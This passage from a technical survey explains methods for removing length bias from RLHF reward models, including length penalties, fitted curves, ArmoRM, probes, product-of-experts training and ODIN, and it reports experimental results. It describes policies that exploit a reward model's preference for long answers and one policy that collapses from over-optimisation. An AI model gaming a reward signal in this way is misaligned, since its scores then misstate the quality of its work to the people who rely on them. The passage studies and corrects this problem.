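In the third experiment, Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training data for a policy. They took about 60,000 instructions, each with five answers written by the model to be trained. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction became a preference pair for DPO. They tested every combination of two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, and compared three ways of scoring.

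| Chat model and reward model | Measure | Before DPO | Original reward | Length penalty | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | Length-controlled win rate | 23.91% | 41.82% | 49.98% | 51.37% |
| | Answer length (characters) | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| | Average of eight benchmarks | 62.69 | 60.45 | 61.75 | 61.94 |
| Llama, GRM | Length-controlled win rate | 23.91% | 41.00% | 48.41% | 50.49% |
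| | Answer length (characters) | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 | 1,858 |
| | Average of eight benchmarks | 62.69 | 60.94 | 62.11 | 61.83 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | Length-controlled win rate | 46.96% | 62.79% | 67.46% | 69.54% |
| | Answer length (characters) | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| | Average of eight benchmarks | 63.69 | 58.88 | 60.52 | 60.79 |
| Gemma, GRM | Length-controlled win rate | 46.96% | 63.21% | 66.28% | 70.45% |
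| | Answer length (characters) | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |
| | Average of eight benchmarks | 63.69 | 55.28 | 57.28 | 58.31 |

The fitted curve gave the best win rate in all four pairings, about 9.5 points above the original reward for Llama and 7 points for Gemma. The length penalty alone achieved between 42% and 85% of this gain. DPO lowered the benchmark average in every case, and both corrections recovered part of the loss.

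The penalty kept answers within a few percent of their original length, while Gemma's answers grew by 17% or 18% with the fitted curve. Subtracting the curve removes the average reward for length but doesn't discourage long answers that score well for their length.

These results are limited evidence about exploitation for two reasons. First, there was only one round of labelling, and the roughly 300,000 labelled answers were also the calibration data. The corrected reward never scored new answers from the trained policy, so the policy had no chance to find lengths or styles for which the curve was wrong. Second, the main metric, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, also removes a fitted length effect. It is a sensible way to check that a policy doesn't win by length alone, but it shares the correction's assumption that length should earn no credit. The benchmark averages don't have this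 problem, but they improved by only 0.9 to 3 points over the original reward.

### Choosing the size of a length penalty

A length penalty replaces the curve with a straight line whose slope a person chooses:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · len(y).

A fixed penalty of α per character needs no calibration data, but the right α depends on the reward model's scale. Eurus-RM-7B's scores run from roughly −1,000 to 1,000, so a penalty of 0.001 per character takes only one point off a 1,000-character answer. The penalty left the model's length correlation at 0.31, while the fitted curve brought it to −0.01. The same penalty overcorrected OffsetBias-RM, a version of Llama 3 that its developers had already trained against such biases, moving its length correlation from almost zero (−0.04) to −0.30.

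Putting every reward model's scores on a common scale first solves part of this problem. When Huang and colleagues standardised the scores before applying the penalty, its average gain on RewardBench rose from 2.18 to 2.75, close to the regression's 2.93. They had also tried ten values of α between 0.0001 and 0.1. The usual value, 0.001, worked best, and some larger values made accuracy fall sharply.

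The right α also depends on how widely the answers' lengths vary. About 80% of the pairs in the DPO experiment differed by less than 600 characters, compared with about 60% in RewardBench and fewer than 40% in the AlpacaEval data. A slope that makes a modest correction for small differences makes a large one for large differences, which is too much if the real bias levels off. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, the penalty lowered the rank correlation with length-controlled AlpacaEval from 0.89 to 0.72, whereas the fitted curve raised it to 0.93.

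Penalties are nonetheless common because they are simple. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes training in which the policy repeatedly generates new answers for the reward model to label. The policy's answers became much longer, so the researchers subtracted a penalty per character from the reward. This shortened the answers and improved the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate and some academic benchmarks, but worsened results on Chat-Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts.

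Some penalties are meant to limit the cost of long responses rather than correct a bias in the reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses grew quickly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The reward model saw only the final answer, so it could not have rewarded the length of the reasoning directly. The developers added a bonus for being shorter than other responses to the same prompt. It had one part for the reasoning and one for the answer, with both coefficients set to 0.5 by hand. The bonuses average zero within each group of responses, which suits methods like GRPO that only compare responses to the same prompt.

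### Subtracting only part of the curve

The fitted curve also has an adjustable strength, set by the constant γ. A developer who thinks some of the length trend reflects real quality can set γ below 1. In the DPO experiment, Huang and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Win rates mostly rose and answers mostly became shorter, but not steadily. For Gemma with FsfairX, γ = 0.4 produced longer answers than no correction (2,570 characters against 2,365).

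*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tests the strength of a fitted length correction in online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new responses, on tasks that include competition mathematics. The reward comes from a critic, a model trained to predict how well a response will do. In 16,384 responses, the critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of that trend was legitimate, because accuracy also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14. The researchers treated as bias only the trend that remained after accounting for correctness.

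They then trained policies with four strengths of correction. Responses became 35.2% shorter during training without correction and 33.6% longer with the full correction. With the two intermediate strengths, length changed by −4.2% and +12.8%. A curve that removes the bias from a fixed set of responses can therefore still push a policy towards longer ones. A developer looking for a strength that keeps length stable has to train policies and measure the length of their responses.

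### Subtracting a verbosity score

ArmoRM is a reward model with a built-in length correction. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict 19 ratings for each answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network takes the prompt as input and sets each rating's weight in the final score. For instance, it might give safety more weight for a dangerous request than for a maths problem.

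Most of the ratings rose with verbosity. The weights can't be negative, so the second network had no way to cancel this out. The developers therefore adjusted every rating before combining them:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose.

They chose each λᵢ so that the rank correlation between rᵢ′ and the verbosity rating was zero on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of rated answers. They then trained the network that sets the weights, using the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. The subtraction is post-hoc for the 19 ratings but not for the final score, because the weights are learned on the corrected ratings.

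Unlike Huang and colleagues' method, this one bases its correction on the verbosity rating, which is the model's own estimate of how wordy an answer is. Two answers of equal length can therefore get different corrections. That could be an advantage, because a long proof is not necessarily verbose, but any error in the verbosity rating carries over into all the other ratings. A zero correlation for each rating doesn't guarantee a zero correlation for the final score, because the weights change from prompt to prompt.

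ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model its developers started from. ArmoRM also differs from that model in its separate ratings and weighting network, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verbosity correction contributed.

Later researchers still corrected ArmoRM's scores for length. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) does this when evaluating trained policies:

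1. For each prompt, compute the mean and standard deviation of reward and length over answers from the reference model.
2. Express the trained policy's rewards and lengths relative to those values.
3. Fit a straight line of reward against length to all the policy's answers, and subtract the length part.
4. Convert the result back to the original reward scale.

The second step deals with the essay-and-trivia problem because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The researchers also fit a new slope for each trained policy, as AlpacaEval's regression does, so the correction always matches the answers it applies to. This works for evaluation, when the answers are final. If they refitted the slope this way during training, the reward would change with every policy update.

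### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation of an answer instead of its score, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. A reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, which a final layer turns into the score. If one direction in the space of hidden states encodes length, the developer can erase the component of h along that direction before the final layer computes the score.

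To find the direction, they gave the reward model pairs of concise and verbose correct answers, like those in the maths test described earlier. The average hidden state for verbose answers minus the average for concise ones, scaled to length 1, gives the direction p. Researchers call such a direction a linear probe. The corrected hidden state is

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The probe requires a set of constructed pairs and access to the reward model's weights, but it doesn't require specifying how the score depends on length. Because the pairs hold correctness fixed, the probe is also less likely to pick up differences in quality than a curve fitted to ordinary answers.

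The table gives the results on the maths test. The gap is the accuracy on verbose correct answers minus the accuracy on concise ones, in percentage points, and should be zero. The last two columns give the pooled correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2, the successor to RewardBench. No RewardBench2 prompts were used to build the probe.

| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
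|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 0.267 | 0.305 |

On both tests, removing the direction eliminated nearly all of DeBERTa's preference for long answers. Its accuracy on verbose maths answers fell from 84% to 47%, about the level of guessing, so its apparent skill on those answers had come from their length.

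For the newer models, the gap on the maths test shrank, but the length correlation on RewardBench2 rose. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rise from 0.369 to 0.441 was statistically significant. The correlation probably rose because these models had been penalising padding, and removing the direction removed that penalty, which raised the scores of long answers. Fein and colleagues consider this the intended effect, but an auditor who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the correction had worsened the length bias.

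Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Most of the loss came from DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which lost about two points each.

A single direction in the hidden states usually held most of the length information. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise answers by their hidden states, removed the direction it found, and trained a second classifier. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.996 to 0.509. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so other directions still held considerable information about length.

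### Subtracting a baseline for each prompt

Wang, Shi and colleagues' 2025 conference paper, *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, addresses a bias towards particular formats. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set a common zero point for scores across prompts, so a reward model can give high scores to all responses to one kind of request. If those responses share a format, the model may come to reward the format itself. In one example, a user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technology article on the subject higher (−3.01) than an actual advertisement (−3.15).

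Their method, prompt bias calibration, is a hybrid of joint training and post-hoc adjustment. The reward model gets a second output, C(x), which it computes at the end of the prompt, before it reads the answer. During training, an extra term in the loss pulls C(x) and the scores of both answers towards each other:

(r(x, y_w) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_l) − C(x))².

C(x) thus learns the average score for each prompt. During PPO, the policy receives r(x, y) − C(x) as its reward. After this correction, the advertisement ranked first with a score of −4.19, while the article scored −5.76.

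The subtraction cannot have caused that change of order, because C(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. For the same reason, it doesn't change the best possible policy, although it may make PPO more stable by reducing the variation in rewards between prompts. The extra loss term can change the order, because it alters the reward model during training. So the part of the method that requires retraining does more to remove the format bias than the subtraction, which looks like a post-hoc adjustment.

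The results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model were mixed. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the calibrated reward raised its score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, from 29.5 to 31.6, and on TruthfulQA from 36.6 to 38.5. General knowledge did not change, and the average on MT-Bench fell slightly, from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. The researchers acknowledge that their extra loss terms reduced accuracy.

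Prompt bias calibration doesn't target length, but Wang, Shi and colleagues also combined it with separate outputs for quality and length, trained together. The combination scored 3.67 on MT-Bench, and its reward model kept an accuracy of 88.2% on chat.

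## Training a reward model together with a bias expert

Joint training corrects for length while the reward model is learning from preference pairs. The technique comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the training examples often made a contradiction by adding "not", so classifiers learned to label examples containing a negation as contradictions. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone. It was right 61.8% of the time on one standard dataset, against 34.2% for always giving the most common answer, although doing the task properly requires the premise. Length is a similar shortcut in preference data because it helps a model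 predict which answer won without using the content.

### Training the bias model first or at the same time

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues both proposed a two-stage remedy. They first train a bias-only model on just the suspect features, such as the words the two sentences share. They then freeze it and train the main model on the same data, combining the two models' predictions as a product of experts, so the main model has to account only for what the bias-only model got wrong. After training, they use the main model alone.

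*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains a main model and a bias-only model at the same time. The bias-only model is trained with its own loss to predict the label from the biased features, while the combined loss updates only the main model. If the two models share a text encoder, the bias-only loss doesn't update it, because that would let the bias into the main model.

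They tested the method on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, where half the pairs are not entailments. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 66.3%. On a fact-checking test in which the wording of a claim gives no clue to the answer, it rose from 56.5% to 66.3%. The two-stage product of Clark and colleagues reached 67.9% on HANS, but the results are only loosely comparable because each team built its own bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the results as similar and say the advantage of training together is convenience.

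### How the product changes the gradient

In a reward model, the label is the answer that the annotator preferred. For one preference pair, let m be the main expert's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let b be the same margin for the bias expert. By itself, the main expert gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(m), and the bias expert gives it σ(b). Their product, rescaled so that the two possible outcomes add up to 1, is

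σ(m)σ(b) / [σ(m)σ(b) + (1 − σ(m))(1 − σ(b))] = σ(m + b).

The margins add because a margin is the logarithm of the odds, and multiplying probabilities multiplies the odds. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m + b), and its derivative with respect to m is

−(1 − σ(m + b)).

The gradient to the main expert is therefore weighted by one minus the combined probability of the correct label. The table gives this weight for several margins.

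| Bias expert's margin for the preferred answer | Weight when m = 0 | Weight when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (confident and right) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| −2 (confident and wrong) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes the same three cases. When the bias expert scores both responses about equally, the main expert trains like an ordinary reward model. When the bias expert strongly favors the wrong response, the main expert still gets a strong training signal even if it already ranks the pair correctly.

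Suppose the main expert does not yet score either answer higher (m = 0) and the bias expert scores the longer answer higher by 2. A pair that the longer answer won then has a weight of 0.12, and a pair that the shorter answer won has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. Without the bias expert, both would have a weight of 0.50.

The bias expert predicts that the longer answer wins 88% of such pairs, because σ(2) is 0.88. If the longer answer does win at that rate, the two kinds of push cancel, since 0.88 × 0.12 equals 0.12 × 0.88. The main expert then gets no net push to score answers by their length.

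### When the bias expert is over- or underconfident

The cancellation depends on calibration, meaning that the bias expert's probabilities match how often longer answers win. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the pairs, which is a log-odds of 0.85, but the bias expert gives it a margin of 2. The combined margin must be 0.85 to fit the data, so the main expert learns a margin of −1.15 for longer answers. That penalty remains after the developer discards the bias expert, and the finished reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers only a 24% chance of winning. If the bias expert's margin is too small, say 0.5, the main expert learns the remaining 0.35 and still favours longer answers.

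Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, studied this problem in two-stage training. They proved that once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, the main model's accuracy on unbiased data falls as the error grows. They then trained bias-only models, calibrated them with temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration, and trained a main model against each version. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's log-odds by one fitted number. Dirichlet calibration, which is more flexible, fits a linear transformation of the model's log-probabilities. The fact-checking and inference columns give accuracy on ordinary test data.

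| Bias-only model | Fact-checking | Fact-checking without the bias | Inference | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 56.5% | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Uncalibrated | 84.0% | 62.0% | 82.8% | 68.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 82.0% | 63.3% | 83.9% | 69.1% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 87.1% | 65.9% | 84.1% | 70.7% |

The gain on fact-checking is clear, but the gain on HANS is less certain because results there varied by up to three points between training runs. Dirichlet calibration also made the bias-only models more accurate, so better calibration may not explain the whole improvement. Temperature scaling, which changes only the model's confidence, added about one point on each unbiased test.

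Xiong and colleagues left out methods that train both models together, because the effect of the bias-only model is hard to measure in joint training. The bias expert's confidence keeps changing during joint training, so there is no finished model to calibrate before the main expert starts learning from it. Xiong and colleagues' theory leads them to predict that miscalibration does more harm when the correct labels are uncertain. Annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so miscalibration probably matters for reward models too.

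Average calibration isn't enough if the bias is reliable on some examples and not on others. In an artificial test of this, Clark and colleagues (2019) started each hypothesis with a token that usually gave away the label and ended it with a marker that showed whether the token could be trusted. The bias-only model received only the first token. The main model also received the marker, and it learned to subtract the bias-only model's prediction when the marker showed that the token was random. Used by itself on those examples, the main model gave the class named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would have given 33%.

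The same could happen in a reward model. On prompts that ask for a single sentence, longer answers may have no advantage. If the bias expert still gives them a bonus, the main expert will learn to cancel that bonus, so it will penalise length on those prompts when used alone.

To deal with this, Clark and colleagues multiplied the bias-only model's contribution by a learned weight that depends on the input. This raised the result from 22.5% to 34.5%. But training can set the weight to zero, and the main model can then learn the bias. This sometimes happened on their other datasets.

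A developer can also weaken the correction, much as a constant below 1 weakens a fitted length curve. Sanh and colleagues added the main model's ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the combined loss. This raised accuracy on ordinary inference data from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailments from 56.4% to 41.4%. With ordinary training, the two accuracies were 84.5% and 26.7%.

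### The reward model of Shen and colleagues

Shen and colleagues applied the product of experts to reward models in 2023. They cite the joint training of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues as the basis for their method, but their bias expert takes the prompt and answer as input, rather than length or another chosen feature. Three restrictions are meant to keep it from learning much more than length.

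| | Main expert | Bias expert |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 billion parameters | 560 million parameters |
| Starting point | Instruction-tuned LLaMA or BLOOMZ | Pretrained BLOOMZ |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |
| Input | Prompt and answer | Prompt and answer with added noise |
| Use in PPO | Supplies the reward | Discarded |

The bias expert's size and learning rate were chosen because earlier work found that small models with high learning rates tend to learn simple patterns. The noise is random Gaussian numbers added to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It obscures the meaning of the words but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The description of the method gives the bias expert a learning rate "typically three times" the main expert's, but the rates reported for the experiments differ by a factor of only 1.6.

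Both experts learn from a single loss on their combined prediction, whereas the bias-only model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues has its own loss and must predict the label by itself. The formula that Shen and colleagues print for the combination takes the logarithm of each expert's score, which is undefined for negative scores. The usual version, which they cite, takes logarithms of probabilities and leads to the sum of margins above.

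They trained on two preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) and rm-static, then ran PPO on three 7-billion-parameter policies with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The baselines were the policy before PPO, PPO with an ordinary reward model and, for one policy, PPO with the bias expert as the reward. None of the baselines used a length penalty or other post-hoc adjustment, so the experiments can't show whether a second expert works better than simple subtraction. Huang and colleagues' fitted curve did not appear until the following year.

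### Shorter answers, but not higher rewards

The table shows the average answer length and the average score from a third-party reward model, GPT-J. The lengths appear to be in characters, since the policies could write at most 512 tokens.

| Policy and prompts | Length: before PPO | Length: ordinary reward | Length: main expert | GPT-J score: before PPO | GPT-J score: ordinary reward | GPT-J score: main expert |
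|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, HH | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.162 | 0.174 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA, HH | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.174 | 0.196 | 0.172 |
| Alpaca, HH | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.191 | 0.241 | 0.221 |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| LLaMA, rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 | 0.182 | 0.262 | 0.249 |
| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.289 |

With the main expert as the reward, answers grew 51% to 70% less than with the ordinary reward model. For Alpaca, the only policy whose answers grew much, this removed about 100 of the 176 extra characters on HH. During training, answers kept getting longer under the ordinary reward model but levelled off under the main expert.

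Shen and colleagues write that their method achieves higher reward scores with shorter answers, but their results only partly support this. They scored every policy with five reward models, including two of their own main experts. The policies trained on the main expert scored higher than those trained on the ordinary reward in 11 of the 30 comparisons. They scored lower in all six comparisons that used the GPT-J reward model. GPT-J may have a length bias too, so these lower scores don't prove that the answers were worse.

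Direct comparisons of answers were more favourable. For Alpaca on HH, human annotators gave the new policy a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary PPO, with ties counted as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 59.6%. A preference for long answers can't explain these wins, because the new policy's answers were shorter. Its win rates against the policy before PPO were lower, at 54.2% and 56.4%. Ordinary PPO may have made the policy slightly worse, and part of the improvement may come from avoiding that damage. Shen and colleagues say they used only a limited number of samples for the human evaluation.

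Some of the difference in length may have causes other than length bias. In one example, the user asks for violence against politicians. The ordinary PPO policy answers and then invents several more turns for both speakers, reaching 962 characters, while the new policy refuses in 294. Shen and colleagues attribute the longer response to the policy collapsing from over-optimisation.

The main expert's scores still rose with length. The rank correlation between length and reward on HH fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the BLOOMZ reward model and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not remove the bias completely. On held-out HH pairs, the main expert was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model of the same type (67.5% versus 66.9%).

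### What the bias expert actually learns

The loss doesn't require the bias expert to learn length and only length. It depends only on the sum of the two experts' margins, so it stays the same if part of the length or quality effect moves from one expert to the other. The separation has to come from the limits on the bias expert's size, speed and input.

If the limits on the bias expert are too loose, it learns to judge quality. The main expert then gets little training on pairs where the preference depends on quality, and discarding the bias expert also discards what it learned about quality. Sanh and colleagues found a similar problem in two-stage training, using a main model with 110 million parameters and bias-only models that read the full text without hand-picked features. The smallest bias-only model, with about 4 million parameters, worked as intended and mostly learned known shortcuts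 such as negation. One with 41 million parameters was so accurate that the main model had to learn almost entirely from its mistakes. The main model's accuracy on ordinary inference data fell to 28%, below the level of guessing. On HANS, it got 97% of the pairs right when the shortcut gave the wrong answer and 3% when the shortcut gave the right one.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained a small and a large model together, much as Shen and colleagues later did. When both models had the same architecture, the result was often worse than with no correction, and the model meant to capture the bias sometimes became the better of the two. Training an unrestricted small model first and freezing it also failed, sometimes leaving the main model performing close to chance.

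They took two precautions that Shen and colleagues' method lacks. They gave the small model an extra loss, with a weight of 0.2, which encourages the pair to use the small model for the simple patterns. They also fit each model's final layer separately to predict the label as well as it can from that model's features. If both models hold the same information, the combined prediction then counts it twice and gets worse, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

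The separate fitting made a large difference in one experiment and a small one in another. On questions about images, using a test set whose usual answers differed from those in training, ordinary training was 57.7% accurate. Training the two models together lowered accuracy to 37.3% without the separate fitting and raised it to 66.1% with it. On inference examples chosen to defeat the hypothesis-only shortcut, accuracy was 75.6% with ordinary training, 77.2% with joint training alone, and 77.6% with joint training and the separate fitting. Joint training alone can therefore work, but the result depends on the task.

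Shen and colleagues' results suggest that their bias expert learned more than length. Its accuracy on preference pairs rose from 56.4% to 66.7% across four model sizes, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. Measuring length doesn't require a larger model, so the larger bias experts must have used other information, despite the noise. Some of that information may have been other shortcuts, but some was probably about quality. He and colleagues point out that even crude features can carry meaning, because the words in a sentence convey a good deal about it even without their order.

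The bias expert learned to favour length. When Alpaca trained on the bias expert's reward alone, its HH answers grew to 684 characters, almost as long as with the ordinary reward. Their GPT-J score fell to 0.148, below the 0.191 from before PPO. The bias expert could have learned both length and quality while the main expert kept a weaker length effect, which fits the remaining correlations.

If the limits on the bias expert are too tight, or if it learns too slowly, the main expert may learn the length effect first. Once the two experts together fit the data, further training does little to move that effect to the bias expert. The bias expert's higher learning rate is meant to help it learn the effect first, so it could matter whether that rate is three times the main expert's or only 1.6 times. Shen and colleagues don't compare the two.

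Discarding the bias expert also doesn't remove information about the bias from the main model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that products of experts and related methods can make the bias easier to find in the model.

### Giving the bias component less freedom

Later methods restrict the bias component more directly. ODIN, for example, trains separate outputs for quality and length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* returns to training in stages. It first trains an ordinary reward model and lets it become biased, then fits a lightweight model of how the reward depends on length, and finally uses the fitted relation to train the bias out. The biased model is trained first because the length effect may not be linear, and its shape is unknown until that model exists.

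*CoLD* (2025) applies the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. It combines an explicit length term with a bias estimator that, like Shen and colleagues' bias expert, reads noisy input. After training, it keeps the estimator and subtracts the estimated bias from each score, so it is partly a post-hoc adjustment.

In Li and colleagues' method, the second component instead learns to predict an unwanted attribute, such as which answer is longer. Each preference pair has a label for that attribute, and the estimator predicts the label from the reward model's internal representation. The reward model trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty on how much its preferences reveal about the attribute, and updates alternate between the two models within each batch. Because the estimator predicts the attribute and not the annotator's choice, it can't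 replace the reward model in judging quality. However, the developer has to name and label the bias in advance, which Shen and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

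## Reward models with a separate length component

Shen and colleagues' bias expert had to learn to detect length during training, and it seems to have learned to detect some quality too. A developer who already knows that length is the problem can measure it and include it in the training loss. The component that models the length effect then doesn't need to be a second language model. In the methods below, it is either one extra output of the reward model or a network with a few thousand parameters.

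### ODIN's two heads

A reward model's final layer, or head, computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, called features. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two heads that take the same features as input. The quality head outputs the score r_Q and the length head outputs r_L. Training minimises three losses together.

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

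−log σ( [r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w)] − [r_Q(x, y_l) + r_L(x, y_l)] ).

As in a product of experts, the two margins add. Since both heads are weighted sums of the same features, a single head with the summed weights would give the same total. The ranking loss therefore does not determine how the score is divided between the heads.

The length loss settles that:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L).

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across one training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it.

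The orthogonality loss is |W_Q · W_L|, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights. It is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular, so it encourages the model to store length and quality separately. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both the length loss and the orthogonality loss without measuring anything. Chen and colleagues prevent this with weight normalisation, which handles the size of each head's weights separately from their direction.

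They add the three losses with equal weights, counting the length loss once for the winning answers and once for the losing ones. After training, they discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward.

In the earlier example, a reward model scored the 60-word answer about bread at 2.0 and the 240-word answer at 2.6. Suppose the length head supplies 0.3 of the short answer's score and 1.2 of the long one's. The quality head then gives 1.7 and 1.4, so the short answer comes out ahead once the length head is gone. (The split is invented.)

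### What changed in the reward model

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model on about 22,000 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Both models started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model. The longer answer was preferred in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
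|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN with all three losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, while accuracy fell by less than one point. Two rank correlations, which don't assume a straight-line relationship, also fell, from 0.42 and 0.34 to less than 0.01.

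The last two columns changed much less. The ordinary model was 47.5 points more accurate when the longer answer had won than when the shorter one had, and ODIN still had a gap of 37 points. Part of that gap may be legitimate, because some of the longer answers were better. But part of it may come from the length loss, which uses a correlation pooled across the winners in a batch and another across the losers, and most of these answer different prompts. The model could therefore reduce the correlation by lowering all its scores on prompts that usually get long answers, while still preferring the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

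### The best score at each answer length

The GPT-4 judge that compared the policies has a length bias of its own, so a higher win rate might only reflect longer answers. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training many policies with different settings and plotting each one's score against its average answer length. The best results form a curve, the Pareto front, and a better reward should give a higher curve. Their win score is

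50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons.

GPT-4 compared answers to 300 open-ended prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. A policy that does as well as the starting model scores 50, and one that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 20% scores 90.

The first experiments tried to limit length only through the settings of reinforcement learning. A larger KL coefficient kept answers short but lowered the win score. Restricting how far PPO can move in one update raised the front of win score against length by about 2.5 points. Capping the reward helped only at some thresholds. The experiments produced no simple rule for choosing all these settings together.

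Chen and colleagues then trained policies on ODIN's quality score with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's extra network with a comparison between each sampled answer and the one the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. With both algorithms, ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward's at every average length from 210 tokens upwards. The starting model averaged 220 tokens, and they suspect that averages below 210 may indicate poor answers. The search favoured the ordinary reward, which was given more computing power and whose front also included runs with reward caps and length penalties.

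A length penalty on the ordinary reward also raised the Pareto front, but less than ODIN did. The *ODIN* preprint lists six penalty sizes for ReMax and four for PPO, ranging from 0.000001 to 0.001 points per token, so one badly chosen value can't explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues also had eight college students compare the ODIN policies with policies trained using the length penalty. They matched the policies in each pair for average answer length, and the students rated answers to 60 prompts per pair. The students preferred the ODIN policy in all five pairs, by the widest margin in the pair with the longest answers, which averaged 260 tokens. In one example, a user asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy's answer corrects the sum in 18 tokens, while the length-penalty policy's answer takes 69, mostly for pleasantries.

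The improvement was in open-ended answers. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, ODIN policies scored within a point of ordinary policies whose answers had the same average length. ODIN scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons.

### Why the penalty stayed a hand-picked constant

A penalty of α per token removes the correlation between reward and length exactly when

α = Cov(r, L) / Var(L),

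which is the slope of a regression of reward on length. A developer could estimate this from the policy's own answers. Chen and colleagues decided against it because the covariance of reward and length can change constantly during reinforcement learning, as the policy's answers change. They made α a constant and tried several values.

ODIN has the same problem. Its quality score is uncorrelated with length on OpenAssistant answers but may still be correlated with length on the policy's answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the correlation completely is hard, partly because the reward model has to score unfamiliar answers during reinforcement learning.

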